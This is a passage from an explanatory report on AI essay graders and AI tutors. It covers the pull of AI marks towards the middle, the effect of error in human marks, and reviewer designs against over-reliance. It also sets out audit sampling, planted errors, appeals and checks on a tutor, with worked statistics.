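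Differences on individual essays were much larger than these averages. The overall AI mark ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 points above it. The researchers' statistical model predicted that ChatGPT would give about 16 points more than the human marker to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 13 points less to an essay with a human mark of 80. ChatGPT's marks for these two essays would therefore be about one point apart, compared with 30 points by human marking.

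ChatGPT gave the highest and most tightly bunched marks when it marked the essays one after another in the same chat, as a busy lecturer might have it do. Giving it examples of human marks and feedback helped only a little. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so a university would have to repeat the test on the model it uses now.

### A fault that no single essay reveals

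A simple example shows why a reviewer would struggle to notice this kind of compression. Suppose that x is the mark an essay deserves, and an AI grader returns

60 + 0.7(x − 60)

The grader keeps only 70% of each essay's distance from 60.

| Mark the essay deserves | Mark the grader gives | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 70.5 | −4.5 |
| 72 | 68.4 | −3.6 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 50 | 53 | +3 |
| 38 | 44.6 | +6.6 |

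If two competent markers often differ by about five points, a lecturer who would have given an essay 75 has little reason to object to 70.5, and even less reason to object to 53 for an essay she would have given 50. If the average essay deserves 60, the class average is also exactly right.

British universities usually award a First for 70 or more and set the pass mark at 40. This grader would deny a First to every essay that deserved 70 to 73 and would pass an essay that deserved 38.

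Compression also builds up over a degree, whereas random errors largely cancel out when different people mark 20 essays. If each mark is typically off by five points, the average of 20 is off by only about 1.1. With compression, a student whose work deserves an average of 72 would graduate with 68.4 and miss a First, although each mark looked reasonable.

The university could find it by comparing many marks at once. Suppose that experts establish the deserved marks for 100 scripts, and that the university plots the grader's marks against them and fits a straight line. With a fair grader, the slope of the line is 1. With this grader, it is about 0.7. The uncertainty in the slope, known as its standard error, is

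noise ÷ (spread of marks × √number of scripts)

If the deserved marks have a spread (standard deviation) of 10 and the grader's marks scatter around the line by 5, the standard error is 5 ÷ (10 × √100) = 0.05. The slope is then six standard errors below 1, which would almost never happen by chance. With only ten scripts, the standard error would be about 0.16, and the university would be much less sure.

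### When human marks cause the same pattern

This calculation assumes that the experts' marks are exactly right. If they contain random errors, even a perfect grader will seem to compress marks. For example, some essays that the experts marked at 80 deserved only 75. A perfect grader gives those essays 75, so its average for the group is below 80. Similarly, its average for essays with low expert marks is above the experts' average.

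The effect can be large. Suppose that human marks have a spread of 10 and that their random errors have a spread of 5. Spreads combine as squares, so the human marks have a variance of 100, of which 25 is error and 75 reflects real differences between essays. If a perfect grader's marks are plotted against these human marks, the slope is

75 ÷ 100 = 0.75

A university that measured a slope of 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.05, could not tell whether the grader was at fault. Marking more scripts the same way would only make this misleading estimate more precise. The grader in the example, which compresses the spread of marks to 70% of its true size, would show a slope of 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.53.

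A second human mark on each script can separate the two causes. If two people mark independently and are equally reliable, the correlation between their marks estimates the share of variation that reflects real differences, which is 0.75 here. Dividing the measured slope of 0.525 by 0.75 gives the true slope of 0.7. The method fails if the two people share a bias, because their marks will then agree more than they should.

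OpRaise acknowledges that human marks are imperfect, but its analysis of compression treats them as the "ground truth" and describes no correction for their errors. Its main graphs plot the gap between AI and human marks against the human mark, so random error in the human marks would by itself produce a slope in the direction it found. The same error would also make the average gap disappear near the centre of each university's marks, as the researchers found.

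Human error is unlikely to explain all of the compression, though. OpRaise also compares the spread of AI marks with the spread of human marks, where a score of 1 means they are equal. The scores range from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. If the score is the AI spread divided by the human spread, a perfect grader would score √0.75, or about 0.87, in the example above. Somewhat noisier human marks would lower that to 0.82. But for a perfect grader to score 0.47, random error would have to make up 78% of the variation in the human marks, which the universities had already moderated.

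The Cardiff study is more exposed to this problem because only one person marked each essay, and the researchers used that mark to select essays from across the range. The highest-scoring essays therefore probably included some that were marked generously. Kay and colleagues recognise that the human marks may be unreliable and recommend comparing AI with a consensus of several markers. But human error alone could shrink a 30-point difference to one point only if the original marks were almost unrelated to the essays' quality.

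## Designing the reviewer's task

By reading the essay, a teacher can find where an AI grader skipped a page or misread an argument, and a school can arrange her work so that she is more likely to catch these errors. But no change to her screen will show her that the grader pulls marks towards the middle.

### Marking before seeing the proposed mark

One protection against automation bias is to hide the AI's mark until the teacher has entered her own. The software can then show her any difference between the two marks, and she has to decide which one fits the essay.

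Jisc describes a looser version, called dual marking, from its pilot. The educator first makes notes on how well the whole piece works and what stands out, while the AI checks each criterion and drafts the feedback. She can then give the AI her comments on both the work and the draft, and it writes a second draft. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) proposes that the grader enter a score, such as 5 out of 10, before the AI drafts an explanation of it. This prevents the AI from influencing the score, but the AI may write a convincing justification for a wrong score.

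The best evidence on whether reviewers should make their own judgment before seeing the AI's comes from a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A teacher who marks before seeing the AI's grade may therefore be better at resisting its mistakes but more likely to stick to her own. A school could reduce this problem by sending work to a second teacher when the two grades differ widely.

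In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked 50 English essays alone, then saw an AI's scores, confidence and reasons and could revise their marks. Nobody saw the AI's scores before marking, so the experiment can't show how much it helps to mark first.

The main cost is time. A teacher who marks every essay first can save time only on writing comments.

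### Showing the system's confidence or reasons

An AI grader could also show the reasons for a proposed mark, or a confidence level. Reasons should help most when the teacher can check them quickly. If the reason is "The essay gives no economic causes", she can look for one in the text and may find a paragraph on trade. "The argument lacks depth" is harder to check because it doesn't tell her what to look for.

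Experiments outside education have had mixed results on whether an AI's explanations help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites some studies in which explanations made people rely less on wrong advice and others in which explanations made them rely on it more. It also cites a meta-analysis that found no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. Explanations also take time to read. At 250 words a minute, a 100-word explanation for each of 30 scripts adds 12 minutes.

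*How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered trial designed to test this with teachers. In a nine-minute online survey, teachers grade several short pieces of student work. Some see no AI mark, some see an AI mark, and some see the same mark with a one-sentence reason and information about the task and rubric. Some of the AI's marks are deliberately wrong. The researchers hoped to recruit 1,500 teachers and planned to finish by the end of January 2026. The registry showed no results in March 2026, and none seem to have appeared since.

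The trial would fill two gaps left by the Greek experiment with human and AI labels. Comparing teachers who see an AI mark with those who don't would show how far a proposed mark shifts teachers' own marks towards it. Including both right and wrong AI marks would show whether reasons help teachers tell right from wrong or just make every mark more persuasive. However, the third group gets both a reason and extra information about the task, so the trial couldn't separate their effects.

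In *Teacher Biases and AI*, the same group (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) also registered a trial that will test whether teachers grade identical work differently under different student names, and whether AI support changes this.

Telling students how accurate a grader is can make them trust it more without helping them find its mistakes. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, tested this with 155 students on an introductory computing course. The students explained in plain English what code did, and a GPT-4 grader marked their explanations. About half of the students, chosen at random, learned how accurate the grader had been in tests and how many student answers those tests had used.

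The informed students rated the grader's accuracy higher than the others did (0.90 versus 0.59 on a scale from −2 to 2), but they were no more willing to have it grade them on a test. The study didn't measure whether either group noticed errors.

The accuracy figures may also have been imprecise. Orgill and colleagues aimed for more than 80% accuracy on at least 20 answers per question. A grader that gets 17 of 20 answers right has a measured accuracy of 85%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be between 62% and 97%.

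The informed students also read that the grader was occasionally wrong and that they could reword an answer it had marked incorrect. They got no similar advice about wrong answers it had marked correct, even though the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which these errors did more harm to learning, because students were less likely to doubt the grader when it had marked their answer correct.

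### Prompts that require a first answer

Prompting the teacher to think briefly before she sees the AI's mark takes less time than having her mark every essay first. She might have to choose a band, such as 10 to 12, before the screen shows the proposed mark. The screen might also show the mark only on request, or after a delay that gives her time to read the essay.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested three designs for reducing over-reliance on AI, with 199 people who changed ingredients to make meals healthier. Some people saw the AI's suggestion straight away with an explanation. Others had to make a decision first, ask for the suggestion or wait for it. This second group followed wrong suggestions less often, but gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also helped more when people enjoyed demanding thought.

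A later study by Fogliato tested requiring radiologists to give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, and the results suggest that this also makes people reject more good advice. In marking, a teacher in a hurry could defeat the requirement by choosing any band to get to the next screen. A school could look for this by checking whether her first bands are related to her final marks.

Some AI tutors already withhold help until the learner has tried, but their trials didn't measure whether this made students better at spotting a wrong hint.

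### Warnings that the system makes mistakes

Warnings cost almost nothing, so they appeal to schools and software companies. Vicente and Matute tested them in three experiments on an imaginary disease. Participants diagnosed patients by judging whether pictures of tissue contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all of the same type.

In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and another read that 80% were correct. In the other two experiments, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the pictures that the AI got wrong.

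| Experiment | Participants | AI without a warning | AI with a warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 29% | 13% ("20% wrong"), 20% ("80% correct") | – |
| 2 | 198 | About 30% | About 17% | – |
| 3 | 243 | 35% | 32% | 4% |

In the first experiment, only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than people without a warning, and only in the second half of the pictures. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that "20% wrong" works better.

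The second and third experiments used the same warning but got different results. A rough combination of the two suggests the warning reduced these mistakes by about 9 percentage points, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16. Even with the warning, people in the third experiment made eight times as many of these mistakes as people who had no AI.

Some participants kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers switched it off. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning then misclassified 24% of these pictures. Those who had been warned misclassified 15%, and those who had never used the AI misclassified 6%. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups wasn't statistically significant, so it is unclear how much the warning helped. If teachers pick up an AI grader's mistakes in the same way, the AI may still influence the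 marks they give before seeing its own.

These experiments are more encouraging than Skitka's, in which the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no significant difference. But the second and third took participants only about 14 minutes, and a teacher who sees the same notice on every script for a year may stop reading it. Warnings can also make people reject correct output, as Puppart and Aru's lesson did with Estonian students.

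### Practice with a system that fails

Schools could also let reviewers experience the system's mistakes before they start work. A school could give new reviewers a dozen scripts with proposed marks, some of them wrong, and show the reference mark and the reason for it after each decision. Reviewers would learn what the grader's mistakes look like, which they can't learn from a general warning.

Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this kind of training in 2008. They had 24 people operate a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults, and some of these people encountered wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers measured complacency directly by recording how much of the relevant information people looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

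People who had experienced failures in training checked more of the information, but still not everything they should have. Those who checked least were the most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it is better evidence that training changes how much people check than that it prevents mistakes.

The French workshop in which students practised judging a chatbot's answers used a similar idea, and its students asked more follow-up questions. But the workshop also taught other things, so its results don't isolate the effect of seeing failures.

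Such training takes perhaps an hour of each teacher's time, plus the work of choosing scripts and agreeing on their marks. The school would have to repeat the training when it changed software, because a new model may make different mistakes.

### Holding reviewers accountable

A teacher may check more carefully if she expects to explain her decisions. For example, the school could choose two of her 30 scripts at random and ask her to explain the final marks to a colleague. At five minutes a script, this would take each of them 10 minutes.

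In a 2000 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who were held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of the mistakes that come from relying on an automated aid. But in a 1998 experiment with professional pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, accountability imposed by the researchers had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful pilots.

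Accountability could also make over-reliance worse. Vicente and Matute point out that people may follow an AI against their own judgement because they fear blame if they contradict it and turn out to be wrong. If a school asks a teacher for a written reason only when she changes the AI's mark, it is safer for her to confirm the mark. The school should also require her to explain some of the marks she confirms.

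### Making correction as easy as acceptance

Grading software often makes it easier to accept the AI's score than to change it. A teacher can confirm a 12 with one click, but if she changes it to a 14, she may also have to rewrite the comments that explain why the essay earned a 12.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this extra work with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly found in it, and judged whether the figure was correct. A random half of the workers also had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong AI figure.

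Workers who had to supply the right figure missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, a difference that disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI without making them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones.

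When few marks are wrong, this reluctance could make the final marks more accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed marks are wrong. A teacher who corrects 40 of them but wrongly changes 48 correct marks leaves 58 wrong. If changing a mark takes extra work, so that she corrects only 35 and wrongly changes only 28, she leaves 43 wrong, although she misses more of the grader's errors. A school that makes correction easier therefore needs to measure how many correct marks its teachers wrongly change.

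Some of the workers had also answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those with favourable views corrected less, missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Sceptics rejected more correct figures, but the additional errors they caught outweighed this. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so making a teacher more sceptical wouldn't necessarily make her a better reviewer.

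The kind of error made a larger difference. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for what counted. In marking, a wrong total is like a wrong digit, while a misread argument is closer to the errors that most workers missed. Making marks easier to change won't help a teacher who hasn't noticed that one is wrong.

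The experiment also tested a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers. It made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. This seems to conflict with the case for training on failures, but the workers apparently didn't learn that those three figures were wrong, whereas a good training exercise would tell them.

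Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge the AI's output and another correct what the first rejects. In a school, a teacher could flag a doubtful mark with one click and pass the script to a colleague, who would have to read it from the beginning. It would take less work to have the teacher type a mark for every script, whether or not she agrees with the AI, and let the software redraft the comments to match her mark, though she would still have to read the new comments.

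### Where researchers have tested these designs

Most of the controlled experiments took place outside education.

| Design | With teachers or students, on marking or tutoring | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Marking first | Used in pilots, without a comparison of errors caught | Veterinary radiologists |
| Confidence or reasons | Students' opinions of a grader; trial with teachers registered | Many experiments, with mixed results |
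| Prompts for a first answer | Tested for learning, not for catching errors | Adults changing meals |
| Warnings | A short lesson for Estonian students | University students and online participants in a simulated medical task |
| Practice with failures | A broader workshop for French students | Operators of a simulated process |
| Accountability | No published trial found | Students in a flight simulator and professional pilots |
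| Easier correction | No published trial found | Online workers checking emissions figures |

A school that adopted any of these designs would rely on results from people with different skills and reasons to be careful. The designs may also interact. For example, a teacher who has to mark first and then explain her marks might defend her first mark even more firmly.

### A time budget for thirty scripts

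Schools also have to fit these designs into the time that AI was supposed to save. Suppose, for illustration, that a teacher has 30 scripts and needs ten minutes to mark each one by hand or four minutes to review a proposed mark.

| How she works | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Marks every script by hand | 30 × 10 | 300 minutes |
| Reviews every proposed mark | 30 × 4 | 120 minutes |
| Marks six independently first, then reviews the other 24 | (6 × 10) + (24 × 4) | 156 minutes |

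Each script she marks independently adds six minutes, so marking six adds 36 minutes, and she still saves almost half the time. Comparing her six marks with the AI's would take a few more minutes.

The six scripts give her a fresh sense of the standard before the AI's marks can influence her. She learns little from them about how often the grader is wrong. If 5% of its marks are wrong and the errors fall at random, there is only about a one in four chance that the six include an error. If she spent the 36 minutes on longer reviews instead, she would have 5.2 minutes for each of the 30 scripts. Nobody seems to have tested which option catches more errors.

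The savings depend heavily on the four-minute review, and Jisc's early findings from a pilot involving 38 colleges and universities give no figure to compare it with. In *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*, Jisc says that dual marking allows both human oversight and time savings, but doesn't say how much time educators saved. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports that AI marking may not save academics any time in the long run. Tom Moule, who leads Jisc's work on AI, told the magazine that the benefit may be richer and more timely feedback for the same effort.

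Jisc published a fuller report in November 2026. According to Student Voice AI's *Jisc AI marking and feedback pilot*, the report found AI most useful for limited tasks such as expanding an educator's notes and structuring feedback.

In Up Learn's *AI isn't saving teachers time* (2026), 56% of 248 British teachers said AI might not save them time because of the checking it requires. Up Learn sells online courses and surveyed its own contacts, so its sample may not be typical.

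Trials that timed reviewers suggest that four minutes per script is optimistic. The Michigan teaching assistants saved no time with AI suggestions. The Brussels graders saved 23%, which would reduce a ten-minute script to 7.7 minutes. At that rate, reviewing all 30 scripts would take 231 minutes, and marking six independently before reviewing the other 24 would take about 245. The second approach would save the teacher 55 minutes on the whole class, compared with 144 in the original example.

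## Audits, planted errors and appeals

Even a careful reviewer misses some wrong marks, and she can't say how many, because she would have corrected the ones she knew about. A school, university or exam body therefore has to measure the missed errors in other ways. AI tutors need separate checks, because nobody approves most of their hints before learners read them.

### Blind second marking of a random sample

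In blind second marking, another person marks the same work without seeing the first mark. To audit an AI grader this way, a university picks scripts at random, including ones whose marks a teacher has already confirmed, and gives a second marker unmarked copies. If the two marks differ by more than an agreed amount, a third marker decides which is right. In the Brussels trial, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had teaching assistants mark a random selection of answers without seeing GPT-5.1's marks.

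If a share p of all marks is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n scripts contains no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of marks are wrong, a random sample of 300 scripts has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. A university that finds no errors in such a sample can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its marks are wrong. With a smaller sample, the error rate could be much higher even if the check found no errors.

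| Scripts audited, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the number of students. An exam board with a million scripts can audit 300 of them, the same number as a board with 10,000. But at ten minutes a script, the audit takes 50 hours, which few single courses can spare.

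The calculation assumes that the second marker recognises every error. If she recognises only 80%, a clean sample of 300 puts the error rate below about 1.25%. If the audit instead finds six errors in 300 scripts, this suggests a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 4.3%.

An audit also covers only the software and the kind of work in the sample. OpRaise found such different results at its three universities that it advises each institution to test AI graders on its own assessments and keep monitoring them. It warns that universities may struggle to keep collecting good human marks, which audits require, once they have moved staff to other work.

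### Separate samples for subgroups and grade boundaries

Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 scripts is weak evidence about a small group of students. If the group makes up a tenth of the cohort, the sample contains about 30 of its scripts, and the group's error rate could still be as high as 9.5%. If one script in twenty is close to a grade boundary, the sample contains about 15 such scripts, and their error rate could be as high as 18%.

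FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes a scoring gap between groups of students that a general audit could easily miss. Two researchers at ETS, an American testing organisation, had GPT-4o mark 13,121 school essays that people had already scored from 1 to 6. The model's scores were almost a point lower than the human scores on average, and the difference was about a quarter of a point larger for Asian American students than for others.

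Suppose that the gap between human and AI scores has a standard deviation of one point. In a random sample with 30 essays from the group and 270 from everyone else, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(1/30 + 1/270) ≈ 0.19

A difference of a quarter of a point is about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 200 essays from each, the standard error falls to 0.1, and the same difference would be 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

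An audit can reveal a difference in scores between groups without showing what caused it. Human raters gave 732 essays the top score of 6, while GPT-4o gave it to three. Asian American students had the highest average human score, so they may have lost more points simply because the model rarely gave a 6. Auditors could check this by comparing students from different groups whose essays received the same human score. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the size of the gap matters less than the method for finding one.

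Audits need to include extra scripts near grade boundaries, because a small error there can change a student's grade. The university then has to weight the results, since these scripts are over-represented in the sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scripts are near a boundary, and auditors check all of them and 100 of the other 900. They find eight errors near the boundary and one elsewhere. The overall error rate is about 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.7%, although 4.5% of the audited scripts had errors.

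### Planted errors in exams and airports

An audit estimates how many errors remain, but it doesn't measure how well a particular reviewer finds them. A school can measure that by planting known errors.

Exam boards already use a related method when they insert pre-marked answers, known as seeds, into an examiner's work. Before marking begins, senior examiners agree on a definitive mark and a tolerance for each seed (Ofqual, 2018), and the examiner doesn't know when she will get one. According to *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), an examiner who marks a seed outside the tolerance may receive guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. Tes reports that if a board permanently stops someone from marking a question, others re-mark the answers she has already marked.

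Seeds, which are essays that already have a reference mark, test whether an examiner marks accurately. To test how well a teacher checks an AI grader, the school also has to show her a wrong proposed mark. For example, it might take an old essay with a reference mark of 14, show her a proposed mark of 10 with comments that support it, and record whether she changes the mark. The test should also include essays with correct proposed marks, to see how many she wrongly changes.

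Airports do something similar with baggage screeners. Software adds the image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of a few real bags, and the screener learns at once whether the item she reported was planted. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Screeners who found more planted items were also more likely to find real ones in covert tests, when people tried to smuggle prohibited items past them, so the planted images measured a real skill. Screeners did find a smaller share of the real items than of the planted ones.

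There is some evidence from education too. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, then look at an AI's ratings of the same videos. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's ratings by at least two points and counted 26 of these as valid planted errors. Participants disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct ratings 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. Participants had already rated the videos themselves and read a warning that the AI could be wrong, so teachers who start from the AI's proposed mark might do worse.

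### Whether planted errors raise detection

Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Short blocks of searches with many targets and feedback make people more willing to report rare targets. According to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, after such blocks people in one luggage-search experiment were no more likely to miss a target when 2% of the bags contained one than when half did, but they raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that these blocks were the only one of seven remedies in that study that helped people find rare targets.

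Two later studies, of airport screeners and of specialists who look for cervical cancer, found that such blocks also made people better at telling targets from everything else. But the effect wears off within a few dozen searches.

Chen and Howe tested whether a steady supply of planted targets would work better than having two people check every image. In their experiments, one person searched half as many ordinary images and spent the time saved on images with planted targets. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more of the ordinary targets but also raised more false alarms. There was no convincing sign that they got better at telling images with a target from images without one.

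No published trial seems to have tested whether planted errors make teachers find more of an AI grader's mistakes. If the laboratory results carry over, teachers would question more marks, including correct ones. Feedback could make them question too many. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer in breast scans.

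### Estimating the errors that a reviewer missed

Suppose a school plants 20 errors among a teacher's scripts and she finds 12. Her detection rate is 12 ÷ 20 = 60%. She also finds nine real errors. If she finds real errors at the same rate, the number present is about

9 ÷ 0.6 = 15

so she missed about six. With only 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and she could have missed anywhere from two to 16.

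Twenty are also too few to rank teachers. Buser and colleagues found that scores based on about 100 planted images had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of images. If teachers differed as much as screeners do, a fifth as many planted errors would give

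(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.32

Most of the variation between teachers would then be noise. A school could still combine their results to estimate the team's overall detection rate.

The estimate of missed errors is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the teacher finds 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, and she found nine real errors, then there were about 30 in total and she missed about 21.

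Airports have struggled to make planted threats realistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), about one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. This raised the detection rate by only about one percentage point. The software's frequent placement of threats in bags that were easy to search had a larger effect. Excluding those images lowered screeners' detection rate by about ten percentage points.

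Dong and colleagues counted only planted errors that people could verify from the video without outside knowledge. This makes the test fair, but catching real mistakes often requires such knowledge. Omissions may be even harder to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The seven errors that no system found were all places where he had deleted information. A school that plants only wrong totals will therefore overestimate how often its teachers notice skipped pages.

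The safest planted errors are probably the AI grader's own past mistakes, found through blind second marking. Planted errors shouldn't be so common that teachers start to expect them. Software has to remove every planted mark before students see their results.

### Sending doubtful marks to people

A school can save time by having people check only the marks about which the AI grader reports low confidence, but they will miss any errors in the other marks. Suppose the AI marks 1,000 scripts and flags 100, of which 20 have the wrong mark. Among the other 900, 18 marks are wrong. Even perfect reviewers of the flagged scripts will correct only 20 of the 38 errors, and the school won't know about the other 18. If people also mark a random 150 of the 900 without seeing the AI's marks, they should find about three errors, which would suggest an error rate of roughly 2% among the unflagged scripts.

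A grader can be confidently wrong when its instructions are flawed. In Brussels, an early marking key gave four points for "factoring correctly", and the model awarded credit for any factorisation, even one that didn't help solve the problem. Marking the answer five times is unlikely to expose such a mistake, because the model follows the same key each time.

Comparing several models has the same weakness. OpRaise's three models gave the same degree band to only 56% of essays, so a university that sent every disagreement to human markers would have to mark 44% by hand. It still couldn't trust the marks the models agreed on, because all three pulled marks towards the middle.

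*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food-assistance payments, shows the value of also checking cases that the AI doesn't flag. When the simulated AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also carried out ordinary reviews. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27, because it couldn't detect some kinds of error.

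### Why appeals can't measure an error rate

Appeals give students a remedy and can reveal a cluster of faults, but they're a poor measure of how many marks are wrong. Ofqual (2014) reported that exam boards had changed 0.6% of grades in England's main school qualifications after challenges. It warned that treating this as an error rate means assuming that unchallenged grades were as accurate as challenged ones. Ofqual later analysed seeds and estimated that the chance of getting the definitive grade in English language and literature was only about one in two. Much of the gap between this and the 0.6% reflects small differences of judgement that an appeal wouldn't change, but it still shows that little can be inferred from the 0.6%.

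Suppose an AI grader gives 50 of 1,000 students the wrong mark, half of them too high and half too low. Nobody appeals against a mark that is too high. Of the 25 students whose marks are too low, ten notice and five of those pay the fee to appeal. All five appeals succeed, so the school changes 0.5% of its marks, although 5% were wrong. Another school with 1,000 students has only five wrong marks, all obviously too low, and doesn't charge a fee. All five students appeal successfully, so that school also changes 0.5% of its marks.

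The success rate of appeals is also a poor measure of a grader's accuracy. A higher fee discourages students who are unsure, so a larger share of appeals will succeed even if the grader hasn't changed. Where appeals can only raise marks, as in Texas, they can't reveal that a grader is too generous. Allowing marks to fall would let appeals expose errors in both directions, but would deter students with a good case. A school should keep appeals free and record which question and criterion each one concerns, but use a random sample to estimate the error rate.

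### Checking an AI tutor

For an AI tutor, the equivalent of blind second marking is to pick messages at random from its transcripts. Staff should read the conversation that led to each message and solve the problem themselves before reading the tutor's explanation, so that a fluent answer doesn't sway them. If 300 random messages contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, provided the readers can recognise errors. The sample should include extra messages on difficult topics, for the same reason that second marking needs extra scripts near grade boundaries.

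Other AI systems could help choose which messages to read. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. But he didn't measure false alarms, and staff would still need to read some messages that no system had flagged.

Learners can also report errors, ideally with a button beside each message that sends the exchange to a teacher. Reporting takes little effort and reports may arrive within minutes, but, like appeals, they depend on somebody noticing the error. A week without reports could mean that the tutor made no mistakes or that learners believed the ones it made.

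Regular tests without AI can reveal problems that learners haven't noticed. They can also identify students who relied on correct answers without learning from them, as in the Turkish trial, where practice grades rose and exam grades fell. The questions should cover material from several weeks earlier, and the wrong options should match likely misconceptions. If many students choose the same wrong option, the teacher can search the transcripts for its source. If they make different mistakes or leave questions blank on work they had practised successfully, they may have relied on the tutor instead of working out the answers themselves. Neither pattern proves that the tutor was the cause, because a mistake might have come from a textbook or a lecture.

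### From a wrong explanation to its correction

Dong and colleagues describe an error that would make a good test of these checks. A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly said that a cell copies its DNA during prophase I, a stage of meiosis. The copying happens before meiosis begins. The AI correctly flagged the error, but all 12 people who rated the video accepted the explanation, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

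Suppose an AI tutor gives six students on a university biology course the same wrong explanation. The tutor sends the course's 120 students about 2,400 messages a week, and the lecturer reads 25 of them.

| Day | What happens | Delay since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tutor gives the wrong explanation. The students find it clear, and none of them reports it. | – |
| 4 | The lecturer reads her weekly sample of messages. The chance that it includes any of the six is about 6%, and this time it doesn't. | 4 days |
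| 18 | The students take a short test without AI. One question asks when a cell copies its DNA, and "prophase I" is one of the options. | 14 days |
| 21 | The lecturer sees that nine students chose prophase I, including the six. | 3 days |
| 22 | She searches the transcripts for "prophase" and finds the explanation. | 1 day |
| 24 | She corrects it in a lecture and writes to the six students. | 2 days |
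| 39 | The next test asks about the same point in different words. | 15 days |

The students believed something false for more than three weeks, and for most of that time the lecturer was waiting for a test. Weekly tests would have shortened the delay. Without any tests, the error might have lasted until the final exam. She could trace it to its source only because she had the transcripts.

### A scheme for one course

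These checks could work together on the same 12-week course. The 120 students each hand in two reports, making 240 scripts. An AI grader proposes the marks, and the students practise with an AI tutor. The assumed times are ten minutes to mark a script by hand and 7.7 minutes to review a proposed mark, as in the earlier example based on the Brussels trial. The other times are illustrative.

| Task | Amount | Staff hours |
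|---|---|---|
| Mark the scripts with the lowest AI confidence by hand | 24 × 10 minutes | 4.0 |
| Review all other proposed marks | 216 × 7.7 minutes | 27.7 |
| Blind-mark a random sample of the reviewed scripts | 60 × 10 minutes | 10.0 |
| Blind-mark extra scripts near grade boundaries | 24 × 10 minutes | 4.0 |
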